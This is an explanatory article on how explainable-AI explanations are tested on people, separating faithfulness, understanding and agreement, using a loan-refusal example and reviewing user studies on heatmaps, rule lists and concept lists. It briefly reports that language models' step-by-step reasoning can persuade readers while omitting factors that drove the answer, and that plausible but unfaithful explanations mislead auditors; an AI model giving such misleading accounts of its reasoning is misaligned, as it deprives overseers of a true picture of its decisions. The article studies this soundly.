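# Human Evaluation of Explanations One Property at a Time: Understanding and Agreement

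## Understanding, agreement and faithfulness as separate properties

Explainable AI is the part of machine-learning research that tries to tell people why a model produced a given output. Nobody can find the reason by reading the millions or billions of numbers inside a modern model, so researchers build methods that generate explanations. They often claim that users understand these explanations or find them right. Human evaluation means testing such claims on participants, and it is easy to test the wrong one. People can understand an explanation and still reject it, or accept one that has nothing to do with what the model did.

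An explanation, for the purpose of such tests, is anything that a person sees as an account of why a model gave an output. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, define it about as broadly, as the information that a model provides to its user. Explanations come in many forms:

- A heatmap. Software that looks for fractures in X-rays colours the patch of bone that weighed most in its verdict. This is the usual way to draw a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output.
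- A rule, such as "if the applicant missed two payments this year, refuse the loan".
- A written rationale. A language model flags a product review as fake and adds: "The reviewer praises the product in general terms and never describes using it."

### One refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications, and the model rejects a woman who has a low income and lives in a certain postcode. An analyst reruns her application with only the postcode changed, and the model approves it. When the analyst restores the original postcode and doubles her income, the model rejects the application again. The model therefore rejected her because of her postcode, not her income.

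Faithfulness (some papers call it correctness or fidelity) is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. The explanation "postcode" is faithful. Understanding is what a person can correctly do or say about the model after seeing the explanation. Somebody who reads "postcode" can correctly predict that the model will refuse the woman's neighbours too, so people understand the model's rule from it. Agreement is a person's judgement that the explanation gives good or right reasons for the output. "Postcode" will presumably do badly on agreement, since most people think an address is a poor reason to deny someone credit.

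If the explanation were "low income" instead, most readers would find it reasonable, because lenders are supposed to care about income. But it would be false of this model. If the woman believed it, found a better-paid job and applied again from the same address, the bank would refuse her again.

| Explanation | Faithful? | Do people understand the model's rule from it? | Do people agree with it? |
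|---|---|---|---|
| "Postcode" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Low income" | No | No | Yes |

The false explanation is hard to catch because postcode and income are correlated. Suppose 100 people apply. The model refuses all 30 who live in the postcode, 24 of whom have low incomes, and approves the other 70, 14 of whom have low incomes. A person who believes the "low income" explanation and uses it to predict the model's decisions gets 24 refusals and 56 approvals right. They are correct for 80 out of 100 applicants despite being completely wrong about how the model works. Their predictions fail only for the 6 applicants refused without low incomes and the 14 approved with them.

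Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful, and researchers usually measure it by agreement. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness and describes a simple way to get plausibility alone, which is to train a text generator on explanations that people wrote. The generator learns to write what a person would say about the decision, with no guarantee that its text reflects the model's actual reasoning. The paper adds that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences. In the loan example, an auditor who reads "low income" has no reason to look for a postcode rule.

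Language models have made this case common. Many of them write step-by-step reasoning text before the answer. According to *State over Tokens* (2025), this text often reads like a logical derivation and convinces human readers, yet it can leave out factors that were critical to the answer. The correctness of the answer is another separate property. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give a wrong answer and still faithfully describe the bad reasoning behind it. It also cites 2026 studies in which people often found a model's explanations persuasive even though its answers were wrong.

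Faithfulness is not easy to establish either. The analyst who swapped the postcode ran one of several kinds of test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes them all as proxies, since nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and notes that the verdict can change with the task and the model. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) similarly complain in *Position* that a heatmap method may pass some faithfulness tests and fail others. A claim that an explanation "is faithful" is therefore incomplete unless it names the test.

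Agreement is useful to measure, but it should not be a target to optimise. Moshkovitz and colleagues think that studies with people should measure whether explanations improve performance on a task, rather than whether users find them plausible or satisfying. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because persuasion is something the explainer wants and not a quality of the explanation. But once the bank knows that the explanation "postcode" is faithful, widespread disagreement with it shows that people object to what the model does.

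On a minority view, agreement is almost all that matters in an explanation. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), the report of a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, includes a talk by Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI. He defines an explanation as an argument for why a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect what the model did. By that standard, "low income" might be a decent explanation if a low income justifies the refusal, though it would still lead the applicant to try to fix the wrong thing.

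### Three meanings of "agreement"

Papers use "agreement" for three different measurements. In the loan example it meant acceptance, where a person sees the explanation and judges whether it gives good reasons.

Agreement can also mean overlap with reasons that people gave beforehand. If ten loan officers were asked why they would reject an application, before seeing any explanation, nine might write "income". The explanation "low income" would then match nine answers, and "postcode" would match none. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a hate-speech benchmark that uses as its reference the words annotators highlighted to justify their own decisions. According to the survey, this approach may not suit free-text explanations, which have no such reference. Because the annotators never judge the explanation itself, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1%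 of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, counted papers that only compared explanations with human annotations as having no human evaluation.

Agreement can also mean that raters agree with one another, which statisticians call inter-rater agreement. If all ten loan officers reject "postcode", inter-rater agreement is perfect and acceptance is zero. If a paper reports "high agreement" without saying which kind, readers can't tell whether the raters accepted the explanations or all rejected them.

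### What a person may understand

"Understanding" has a similar but worse problem, because the word seems to need no definition. Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) observe in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* that explainable AI is meant to produce understanding but still has no clear definition of it.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, approached the question through what experimenters actually measure. They collected 32 papers that tested explanations on people with quantitative measures, left aside subjective ratings, and found that every measure concerned one of three things. Each is a function of the input X, here a loan application:

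- The right answer to the task, f(X). Would this applicant repay?
- The model's decision rule, g(X). Does the model approve or refuse her?
- The model's error, z(X), which equals 1 when f(X) and g(X) differ and 0 when they match. Did the model get her wrong?

Each person has their own version of each function, and understanding is how close that version is to the real one. An experimenter can measure participants' version of g by asking what the model will decide, and their version of f by asking them to make the lending decision themselves with the model's output in view. In a yes-or-no task, the second question also measures their version of z, because anyone who sees that the model refused and can tell that the refusal was a mistake knows that the applicant would have repaid.

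People in different roles need to understand different objects. Chen and colleagues suggest that loan officers mainly want to understand f, since their job is to make good decisions. Loan applicants may care more about g, and especially about z, because they can appeal an error. An auditor wants to know whether g and z comply with the law.

Most explanations derive from g. Chen and colleagues' main theoretical result is that, without some assumption about what people already know of the task, an explanation can improve a person's grasp of g but not of f or z. In the loan example, "postcode" lets a reader work out the model's rule, but whether the refusal was a mistake depends on whether people in that postcode repay their loans, information the explanation doesn't include. A reader who already knows that they mostly do repay can suspect an error. The proof assumes that the model provides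 no information about the right answer beyond its prediction. Their experiment with participants supports the role of prior knowledge but doesn't directly confirm the theorems. Still, the result gives one reason why studies of explanations disagree so much, because participants bring different knowledge and few studies measure it.

A study in which people make better lending decisions with an explanation does not show that they understand the model, although they may, because it measured their decisions rather than their understanding.

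A different account defines understanding by abilities, meaning what a person can do with regard to a system. It draws on philosophy, on educational psychology and on human-factors research, where tests of understanding have long been tests of ability, and it sorts the abilities into six clusters. For the bank's model they look like this:

1. Recognising: seeing that the output means "refused".
2. Assessing: judging whether that output is inadequate or unreasonable.
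3. Predicting: anticipating what the model will decide about the next applicant.
4. Intervening: changing an application so that the model approves it, or changing the model itself.
5. Explaining: stating what caused the refusal, or how the parts of the model produce it.
6. Designing: specifying a system that would do the job properly.

The later properties tend to be more demanding, though the order is loose. A programmer who can describe exactly how the model works may not know enough about lending to tell whether a particular loan refusal was fair.

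Predicting a model is one ability among several, and not always the one that matters. A person can learn to predict a model by watching enough of its decisions, without knowing how it reaches them. To intervene, that person has to know which input to change, as the woman with the new job found out. A prediction test is therefore good evidence that people can predict the model, but weaker evidence that they could contest a decision or repair the system.

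Some philosophers object that abilities result from understanding but are not understanding itself. Someone might understand the model completely and be unable to put it into words. The objection is fair philosophically, but it changes little for experimenters, because they can only measure understanding that shows in what a person does or says.

### Testing a property and ranking methods

Many studies have participants compare two or more whole methods and judge which is better, instead of testing a single property. One example is *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review detection in which 166 people from the recruitment site Prolific went through six product reviews. Each review came with two explanations, one that highlighted words and one narrative written by a language model, and participants compared them on a list of quality dimensions.

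A company can use this design to find out which of two explanations its users prefer, but not why they prefer it. A narrative differs from highlighted words in length, in format, in how much it conveys and in how confident it sounds, and a preference could come from any of these. The ranking may also no longer hold if a different language model writes the narratives. A test of one property changes one of these features, keeps the others fixed, and measures one outcome.

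Subhash and colleagues argue more broadly for thinking in properties. An explanation that lists what a loan applicant could change to get approved should be short and must contain no false positives, because she will act on each item. A scientist who studies a model of protein interactions has time for a long list and can weed out false positives with her own expertise, but a missing item means a lost discovery. No single ranking of methods could serve both. Researchers mostly don't know yet which properties each setting requires. If they did, they could check a method for those properties before running expensive user studies.

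Subhash and colleagues found that the same property may be called robustness in one paper and stability, or even fidelity, in another. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth reported nearly 250 proposed evaluation properties across 160 publications. He recommended that researchers specify whether participants are supposed to understand the explanation, the output or the model. In the loan example, everyone understands the phrase "low income", but it leaves them with a false picture of the model.

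### Who takes part, and on what task

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels that most later literature uses.

Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task. Radiologists use the fracture software to diagnose patients, or loan officers handle actual files, and the experimenter checks whether they catch more errors with the explanation than without it. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much a human expert's explanation would have helped. This level of evaluation costs the most and gives the strongest evidence that an explanation is useful.

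Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on a simplified task. The participants can be lay people, who are cheaper and easier to find than radiologists. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to be different. This kind of evaluation suits general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people understand best under time pressure.

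Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. It uses a formula, such as the depth of a decision tree, as a proxy for quality, assuming that people find shallow trees easier to read. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly where experiments with people have already validated the type of model, or where a method is too immature to test on anyone. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that researchers skip this condition and optimise formulas that nobody has connected to any human task.

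These levels describe a study's participants and task, but not which property it measures. In a "human-grounded evaluation", participants might choose the better of two explanations, which measures a preference close to agreement, or predict the model's output, which tests whether they understand its rule. Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a model, so even if every participant finds "low income" convincing, that does not make it true of the bank's model.

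### How often anyone tests explanations on people

Explainability papers don't often include user studies. In the most recent count, Moshkovitz and colleagues looked at 617 explainability papers from the 2023 to 2025 editions of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three main machine-learning conferences. About 11% claimed to include a user study, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. By the same procedure, the share with a user study was 19% at CVPR 2025, a computer-vision conference, and 20% at ACL 2025, which covers language technology.

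A language model read the papers and recorded only what they claimed. The authors checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The checks were also spread over 20 questions, an average of only about one per question, so they provide little evidence about the model's accuracy on user studies. The 11% is therefore only a reasonable estimate.

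Suh and colleagues found a far lower share. Of 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database, 253 mentioned human testing in the title or abstract, and 128 (0.7%) had done any. This is almost certainly too low, because their search looked for words like "user" or "human" just before words like "evaluation", "test" or "interview", but not "study", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". They note that even a tenfold error would bring the share to just 7%. An earlier review they cite found that one in five of 300 papers from top conferences had done an evaluation with actual users. For papers at the main AI conferences, the share seems to be roughly between one in ten and one in five. Conferences on human-computer interaction do better, but Moshkovitz and colleagues did not count them.

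Practice outside publications looks similar. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Four had run a user study. Fifteen had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, which checks for overlap with human reasons, and eight had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

The studies that do involve people are often weak. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many asked participants little more than "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" A yes shows neither that the person could predict the model nor that they thought its reasons were good.

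## Varying one property of an explanation and holding the rest fixed

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether more faithful heatmaps help people understand a model's decision rule. One shortcut is to score existing heatmap methods for faithfulness with software, show people heatmaps from several of them, and test whether those from higher-scoring methods help people understand the rule better.

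Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, varied the feature-attribution method, comparing six methods on three image tasks with 1,150 participants. Participants first studied a few images with the model's outputs and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then tried to predict the model's output on new images without heatmaps. Researchers call this task forward simulation, and simulation accuracy is the share of predictions that match the model's outputs. Each method's score is its group's accuracy divided by that of people who trained without heatmaps, so a score of 1 means the heatmaps made no difference.

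The best method varied by task. On photographs of huskies and wolves, where the model had learned to rely on the background instead of the animal, Grad-CAM scored 1.34 and Saliency 1.06. On leaves from two plant families, Saliency scored 1.13 and Grad-CAM 1.10. On two species of fox, no method helped. Colin and colleagues also measured each method's faithfulness by removing the pixels its heatmap marked as most important and checking how far the model's confidence dropped. Faithfulness did not explain the differences in usefulness, and if anything, the more faithful methods were slightly less useful.

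These results don't show that faithfulness is useless or harmful, because the six methods also differ in how much of the image they colour and how cluttered the result looks. On the husky task, the methods with the simplest heatmaps (those that compress to the smallest files) helped people most. If faithful heatmaps also tend to be cluttered, the clutter could cancel out a real benefit of faithfulness, and six methods are too few to separate the two effects statistically. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to all such comparisons in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They add that the faithfulness scores of the compared methods often differ so little that an effect would be hard to detect.

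### From a property to a variable

The alternative is to build the explanations so that they differ in one property by known amounts. This begins with a formula, because the everyday name of a property rarely picks one out. Take complexity. Explanation A of a loan refusal gives "postcode" 91% of the weight and nine other features 1% each. Explanation B divides the weight equally among three features. By a simple count of features, A is more complex, 10 against 3. But Subhash and colleagues also list entropy as a measure of complexity:

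H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the weight that feature i gets. Entropy is high when many features share the weight evenly. A has an entropy of 0.50 and B has an entropy of 1.10, so B is more complex by this measure. Subhash and colleagues warn that entropy is convenient to compute but may not match what people find complex. A study that "varied complexity" could therefore have varied either of two measures that can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

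Next, the experimenter chooses the levels of the property to test. Two levels are enough to find out whether the property matters, and more can show whether its effect is gradual or sudden. The levels should cover the range that real methods produce, since a result about heatmaps far worse than any real one has little practical use.

Everything except the property being tested should stay the same, including the colours, the layout and the cases that people see. If one group gets easier loan applications than another, the effect of the easier cases will look like an effect of the explanation.

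The last step before recruiting participants is to measure the finished explanations, including the properties that were supposed to stay fixed. For example, if software makes heatmaps less faithful by shifting the highlighted region sideways, part of the region may fall off the edge of the picture, which also makes it smaller.

### Heatmaps that miss their target

Baer and colleagues' own experiment is the clearest example of the approach. They invented a classifier instead of training one. Each item was a line chart of a random walk with 200 time points, in which each value equals the previous one plus a small random step. They added a peak or a valley 30 points wide somewhere in each chart. The invented classifier assigned charts with an added peak to Class A and charts with an added valley to Class B.

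A random walk has many bumps of its own, so it is hard to tell from the chart alone which bump determines the class. The heatmap marks where that bump is but doesn't reveal the class, because peaks and valleys could appear anywhere. The participant still has to look at the shape of the line there.

With a real model, any faithfulness score is an estimate, but here the authors had decided the reason themselves, so they knew what it was. Participants also had no prior knowledge to rely on, whereas in the husky task they could use their own ideas of what a wolf looks like.

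To make a heatmap less faithful, the authors shifted the highlighted region left or right at random. At 70% overlap, 21 of the 30 highlighted points lay on the real peak or valley and 9 lay next to it. Every heatmap then received the same kind of noise and smoothing, so heatmaps with 100%, 85%, 70% and 55% overlap all looked alike. These percentages describe the region before the noise and smoothing, so anyone who copies the design should recalculate the overlap on the final heatmaps.

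The 200 participants came from Prolific and had at least a bachelor's degree. There were about 50 per level, a sample size chosen to detect differences of roughly nine percentage points. Each person saw heatmaps of only one level. They predicted the class of 20 training charts, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then predicted 20 test charts without feedback. Half the charts belonged to each class, so guessing would give an accuracy of .50.

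| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Mean simulation accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and at 55% than at 100%. It hardly changed between 70% and 55%, and the authors could rule out a drop of .10, or two extra errors in 20 charts. They read this as a sign of a threshold somewhere above 70%. That may be right, but people at 70% were already close to guessing, so accuracy had little room to fall further, and an easier task might have shown a difference.

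The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Accuracy was .066 lower at 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from .148 lower to .017 higher. In a test of 20 charts, that ranges from about three more errors to a third of an error fewer. This matters because Baer and colleagues consider faithfulness differences of this size plausible between real methods. Somebody who improves a method's faithfulness from 85% to 100% still can't say whether users would benefit.

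#### What the averages hide

Scores in the 100% group had two peaks. Of its 51 members, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 charts correctly, while many of the others stayed near chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody scored above .75. Less faithful heatmaps therefore reduced the number of people who learned to make the predictions, rather than lowering everyone's score a little. Even a perfectly faithful heatmap left more than half of its readers below .8, perhaps because it shows which regions influenced the model and leaves readers to work out what mattered there. Colin and colleagues suspect that the same weakness explains why heatmaps failed on the foxes, since the highlighted regions looked much alike in both species.

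After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 high scorers in the 100% group, only 12 named the peaks and valleys. Nine named something else, such as the overall trend, and two reported no pattern. These 11 people could predict the model but could not correctly say what it did. Some may have learned a habit that worked without understanding the rule, and others may have lacked the words to describe the peaks and valleys.

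The reverse also happened in the 85% group, where 17 people named the rule but only 8 of them scored at least .8. If the experiment had tested understanding only by asking for the rule, the 85% group would have looked no worse than the 100% group. The effect of a property can therefore depend on which ability the experimenter measures.

Across all four groups, 23 participants described only the heatmap, for instance by saying that the AI focused on the hot areas. They may not have realised that the line underneath mattered, which is a problem with the format that making the explanation more faithful would not fix.

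Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell much less than their accuracy did. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% overlap, 40% and 37% still agreed, although hardly anyone in those groups could predict the AI. In the 100% group, where the heatmaps were fully faithful, the correlations between accuracy and the five rating questions ranged from .28 to .43. In the other groups, most were near zero. This analysis was exploratory and the groups were small, but if the result holds up, self-ratings are least informative when explanations are bad, which is when a warning would be most useful.

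#### How far the result reaches

Baer and colleagues acknowledge that this much control meant using a simple rule and no real model. Every unfaithful heatmap was also wrong in the same way, by pointing slightly to one side. Real methods may instead scatter colour over irrelevant points or systematically favour some part of the input, and people might find those errors easier or harder to deal with.

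The study also had no group without an explanation, so near-chance accuracy at 70% could mean either that the shifted heatmaps were useless or that they drew attention away from the right place. A developer should improve a useless heatmap but switch off a misleading one. The imaginary AI was also always right, so a heatmap that was faithful to the AI was right about the task. With a real model that has learned a bad rule, a heatmap can be faithful to the model and wrong about the task.

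### Length, new concepts and repeated terms

The approach goes back at least to *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* by Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018). They varied three properties of decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules, rather than comparing different forms of explanation, such as decision trees and tables.

The rules concerned aliens, to whom an imaginary system recommended meals in one setting and medicines in the other. Aliens have no known tastes or diseases, so participants could not answer from experience. The screen listed which foods counted as grains or which drugs counted as antibiotics. Participants saw the rules, the alien's situation and the recommendation, and decided whether the recommendation followed from the rules, which it did half the time.

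The authors wrote all the explanations by hand and varied three properties. The first was length, which they varied through the number of lines and the number of terms in each rule's conclusion. The second was the number of new concepts. For example, one line might define "windy" as "coughing or checking the news", and a later rule would specify what the alien wants to eat when it is windy. In other versions, the rule used "coughing or checking the news" directly. The third was how often the terms that described the alien's situation appeared in the rules.

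Three properties in two settings made six experiments, each with 100 people. The authors then excluded those who had failed practice questions, which left 452 of the 600. For the people who answered correctly, they estimated how much time each change added:

| Change to the explanation | Levels | Seconds added, meals | Seconds added, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 2, 6 or 10 lines | 3.8 | 3.3 |
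| One more term in the conclusion | 2 or 5 terms | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| One more new concept | 1 to 5 concepts | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| Spelling concepts out instead of defining them | yes or no | −15.3 | −11.8 |
| One more repetition of the relevant terms | 1 to 5 repetitions | 2.4 | 2.1 |

Accuracy barely changed. Only two of the ten tests on accuracy remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, both in the medicine setting. Longer explanations led to more errors there and, oddly, more new concepts led to fewer. Narayanan and colleagues speculate that some kinds of difficulty make people think more slowly and carefully. The small effects on accuracy probably also reflect the instructions, which put accuracy ahead of speed, and the exclusions, which had removed the people most prone to errors. Measuring only accuracy would have made a ten-line explanation look nearly as good as a two-line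 one, although by the estimates above it takes 26 to 30 seconds longer to use.

Each extra line also lowered people's rating of the explanation by 0.17 to 0.19 points on a ten-point scale, so going from two lines to ten lowered it by about a point and a half.

Participants were slower when an explanation defined a concept such as "windy" once than when it spelled the concept out, and they tended to like the definitions less. This surprised the authors, who had expected the definitions to save time.

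Even in this careful design, adding definitions also changed a second property, length, because each definition adds a line. These explanations contained three concepts on average, so the versions with definitions were about three lines longer. Judging by the length experiment, three extra lines add 10 to 11 seconds, which is most of the 12 to 15 seconds that the definitions added. The comparison is rough, since the two experiments used different people and a definition is not quite like an extra rule. Narayanan and colleagues noticed the overlap and think that the effect is larger than the extra lines alone would produce.

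In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues, many of them from the same team, repeated the experiments with three tasks. Participants had to predict a valid recommendation, check a given one, or decide whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a recommendation was correct. The researchers wanted to know whether the results depended on the task, because earlier findings on model size conflicted. Some studies had found larger models harder to predict, while others had found them easier to interpret, and it was unclear whether the cause was the task, the type of model or the definition of interpretability.

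In every task and both settings, new concepts affected performance most, followed by length and then repeated terms. Each simplification can make a model less accurate, so this ranking helps people who build models choose the simplifications that readers notice. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a longer technical report, states in its abstract only that new concepts matter more than repeated terms, so length's place in the middle is perhaps less certain.

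A weakness of the design is that they wrote only one set of rules for each combination of levels and reused it in all three tasks with the words shuffled. Only two sets had ten lines, one with short conclusions and one with long ones. If either happened to have an awkward structure, some of the effect of that structure would look like an effect of length, and it would do so in every task. Writing several sets for each combination would be safer. Baer and colleagues were less exposed to this problem because a program generated their charts at random.

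### How many concepts people can use

Some explanations of image classifiers list the things in a picture, called concepts, that count for or against an output. The output "bedroom" might gain 4.2 points for a bed and lose 1.5 for a coffee table. The methods that produce these lists draw on hundreds of concepts, sometimes over a thousand. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested how many concepts people can handle.

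The 125 participants were in four groups, which all saw the same pictures. Three groups got explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and the fourth got ten example images for each possible output instead. In the concept groups, participants ticked the concepts present in each picture, the screen added up the points for four possible outputs, and participants chose the output they thought the model had given.

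| Explanation | Median time per picture | Concepts recognised, of those present | Accuracy at predicting the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, accuracy is how often the output with the most points, based on each person's ticks, matched the model's output. The study used only pictures for which perfect ticking would always lead to the model's output, so the errors, about a third of the answers, came entirely from concepts that people misjudged.

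People spent more time in total when there were more concepts, but less on each one, about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts and 1.4 with 32. They may have recognised fewer because they hurried. The concepts in the longer lists may also have been harder to spot, in which case the number of concepts isn't the whole cause. An experimenter could check this by comparing recognition only for concepts that appear in all the lists.

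Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should not have more than 32 concepts. The evidence for that number is weaker than the evidence that long lists are tiring. Accuracy was practically the same with 8 concepts as with 32, and nobody did the task with more than 32. The limit is based mainly on a second part of the study, in which participants chose the length they preferred: 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that developers debugging a model might accept longer explanations.

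### Properties that move together

The second part of that study asked participants to weigh correctness against simplicity. They saw bar charts of how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts gave the model's actual output. No short explanation could be as correct as a long one, because the model used more information than a short list can hold. Some properties of an explanation therefore can't vary independently, at least for a given model.

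Subhash and colleagues describe several such conflicts. The best known is between faithfulness and brevity. If a model is simple enough to serve as its own explanation, there is no conflict. Otherwise, an explanation gets closer to the model as it gets longer, and at the extreme one could print all the model's parameters, which would be perfectly faithful and no use to anyone. The conflict is built into LIME, a popular method that approximates a model near one input with a simpler one. LIME looks for the approximation with the lowest value of

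(mismatch with the model) + λ × (complexity of the approximation)

A larger λ gives a shorter explanation and usually a less faithful one. An experimenter who creates short and long explanations by changing λ therefore changes both properties, and can't attribute the result to either alone.

Stability, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations, can also conflict with faithfulness. An explanation that never changes is perfectly stable but gives no information about particular inputs. A common way to stabilise heatmaps is to average them over many slightly altered inputs. According to research reviewed by Subhash and colleagues, this averaging can greatly reduce faithfulness, but under some assumptions it increases faithfulness, so it's worth measuring the effect in each case.

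Even faithfulness consists of parts that are hard to separate. An explanation can fail by including something false or by omitting something true. Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Todd Kulesza and colleagues that varied both, under the names soundness ("nothing but the truth") and completeness ("the whole truth"), and found completeness important for forming an accurate picture of a recommender system. In Baer and colleagues' heatmaps, the two always fall together. Because the highlighted region stays 30 points wide, every point that slides off the target leaves one true point uncovered. To change only one of them, the experimenter has to change the size of the region:

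| Highlighted region | Points highlighted | True points covered (of 30) | Soundness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 30 | 21 | 70% | 70% |
| Widened | 43 | 30 | 70% | 100% |
| Narrowed | 21 | 21 | 100% | 70% |

Soundness is the number of true points highlighted divided by the total number of points highlighted, and completeness is the number of true points highlighted divided by 30. Fixing any two of soundness, completeness and size therefore determines the third. Baer and colleagues kept size constant, which is sensible because people would notice a wider heatmap. But soundness and completeness then changed together, so their result doesn't show whether a developer should worry more about false highlights or missing ones.

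One way to avoid a conflict between properties is to change the model as well. Narayanan and colleagues' ten-line explanations were exactly as faithful as their two-line ones because the imaginary system they described also had more rules. This separates length from faithfulness, but length now varies with the system's complexity. A developer can learn from the result how much harder it is for people to use the full rules of a more complicated model, but not whether she should shorten the explanation of the model she already has.

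An experimenter can also vary both faithfulness and length, testing every combination. For the bank model that refuses people by postcode, the short explanations could be "postcode", which is faithful, and "low income", which is not. The long ones could give the same reasons in three sentences, for instance that the model refused the application because of its postcode and would have done so whatever the applicant's income, savings or job. With these four groups, the experimenter can estimate the effect of faithfulness at each length and the effect of length at each level of faithfulness. This works only because the true rule fits into one word. A rule with twenty conditions has no faithful one-word version, so there could be no short, faithful group.

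In that case the experimenter can test several explanations ranging from short and rough to long and exact. Subhash and colleagues cite a proposal to evaluate explanations across this whole range instead of at one point in it. Such a study can find the best compromise for a particular task and group of users, but the experimenter cannot attribute the result to brevity alone because length and exactness change together.

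## Testing understanding by asking people to predict the model

An experimenter can directly test how well people understood a model's decision rule from the explanations by asking them to predict the model's outputs. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 user studies and listed 25 that measured understanding objectively, through tasks such as this one, rather than participants' own ratings.

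In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new input. Another test is counterfactual simulation, in which they see one input with the model's output and predict the output for a changed version of that input. For the bank's loan model, participants might be asked, "The model refused this woman. Would it still refuse her if she earned twice as much?" Those who have read the explanation "postcode" will answer yes, and those who have read "low income" will answer no.

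### The procedure

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, set out a procedure that later studies have adapted. Applied to the loan model, forward simulation goes like this:

1. Instructions. Participants learn that they must predict what the model will decide, even if they think it is wrong. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, called the model "the robot" and told people to guess its answer, not to give their own opinion.
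2. Practice and screening. A short test checks that people understand the task and can read the explanations. Hase and Bansal dropped two people who scored too low.
3. Learning without explanations. Participants study 16 past applications, each with the model's decision and the correct one.
4. First prediction round. They predict the model's decisions on 16 or 32 new applications, without looking back at the examples and without learning whether they were right.
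5. Learning with explanations. They study the same 16 examples again, now with an explanation of each decision.
6. Second prediction round. They predict the applications from step 4 again, with no explanations on the screen.

In both rounds of counterfactual simulation, participants see an application, the correct decision, the model's decision and a changed application, and they predict the model's decision on the changed one. In the second round, they also see an explanation of the model's original decision. Counterfactual simulation needs no separate learning phase.

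The result in either case is the gain:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

A participant who gets 20 of 32 right in the first round and 24 in the second goes from 62.5% to 75%, a gain of 12.5 percentage points. Subtracting the first-round score matters because people can learn a lot from examples alone. Hase and Bansal's participants averaged about 70% in forward simulation before seeing any explanations, and researchers who ran only the second round would have attributed all of that accuracy to the explanations.

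Using the same test items in both rounds keeps the difficulty constant. Hase and Bansal argue that any improvement must therefore come from the explanations, but this is slightly too strong, because by the second round people have also studied the examples twice and had more practice at predicting. A group that goes through both rounds without explanations would show how much the extra study and practice contribute. The experimenter can also use fresh items in the second round, if half the participants get the two sets in the opposite order. Fresh items are essential if people learn the right answers after the first round, since otherwise they could answer from memory.

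Participants should also have to answer every item. If they can skip items, an explanation that applies to two cases out of 32 can look perfect, because people answer those two correctly and leave the rest blank.

### Scoring well without understanding the model

People can match a good model's outputs by doing the task themselves. Suppose a model sorts photographs into cats and dogs and is right 90% of the time, while people are right 95% of the time. A participant ignores the explanations and simply names the animal. There are only two classes, so this matches the model whenever both are right or both are wrong:

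0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86

An accuracy of 86% looks like good understanding, but this person knows nothing about the model. The remedy is to choose test items so that the model is right on half of them and wrong on the other half. The same participant then scores

0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.50

which is no better than tossing a coin. Hase and Bansal balanced the classes as well, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs in each, so that always naming the same class would also score 50%.

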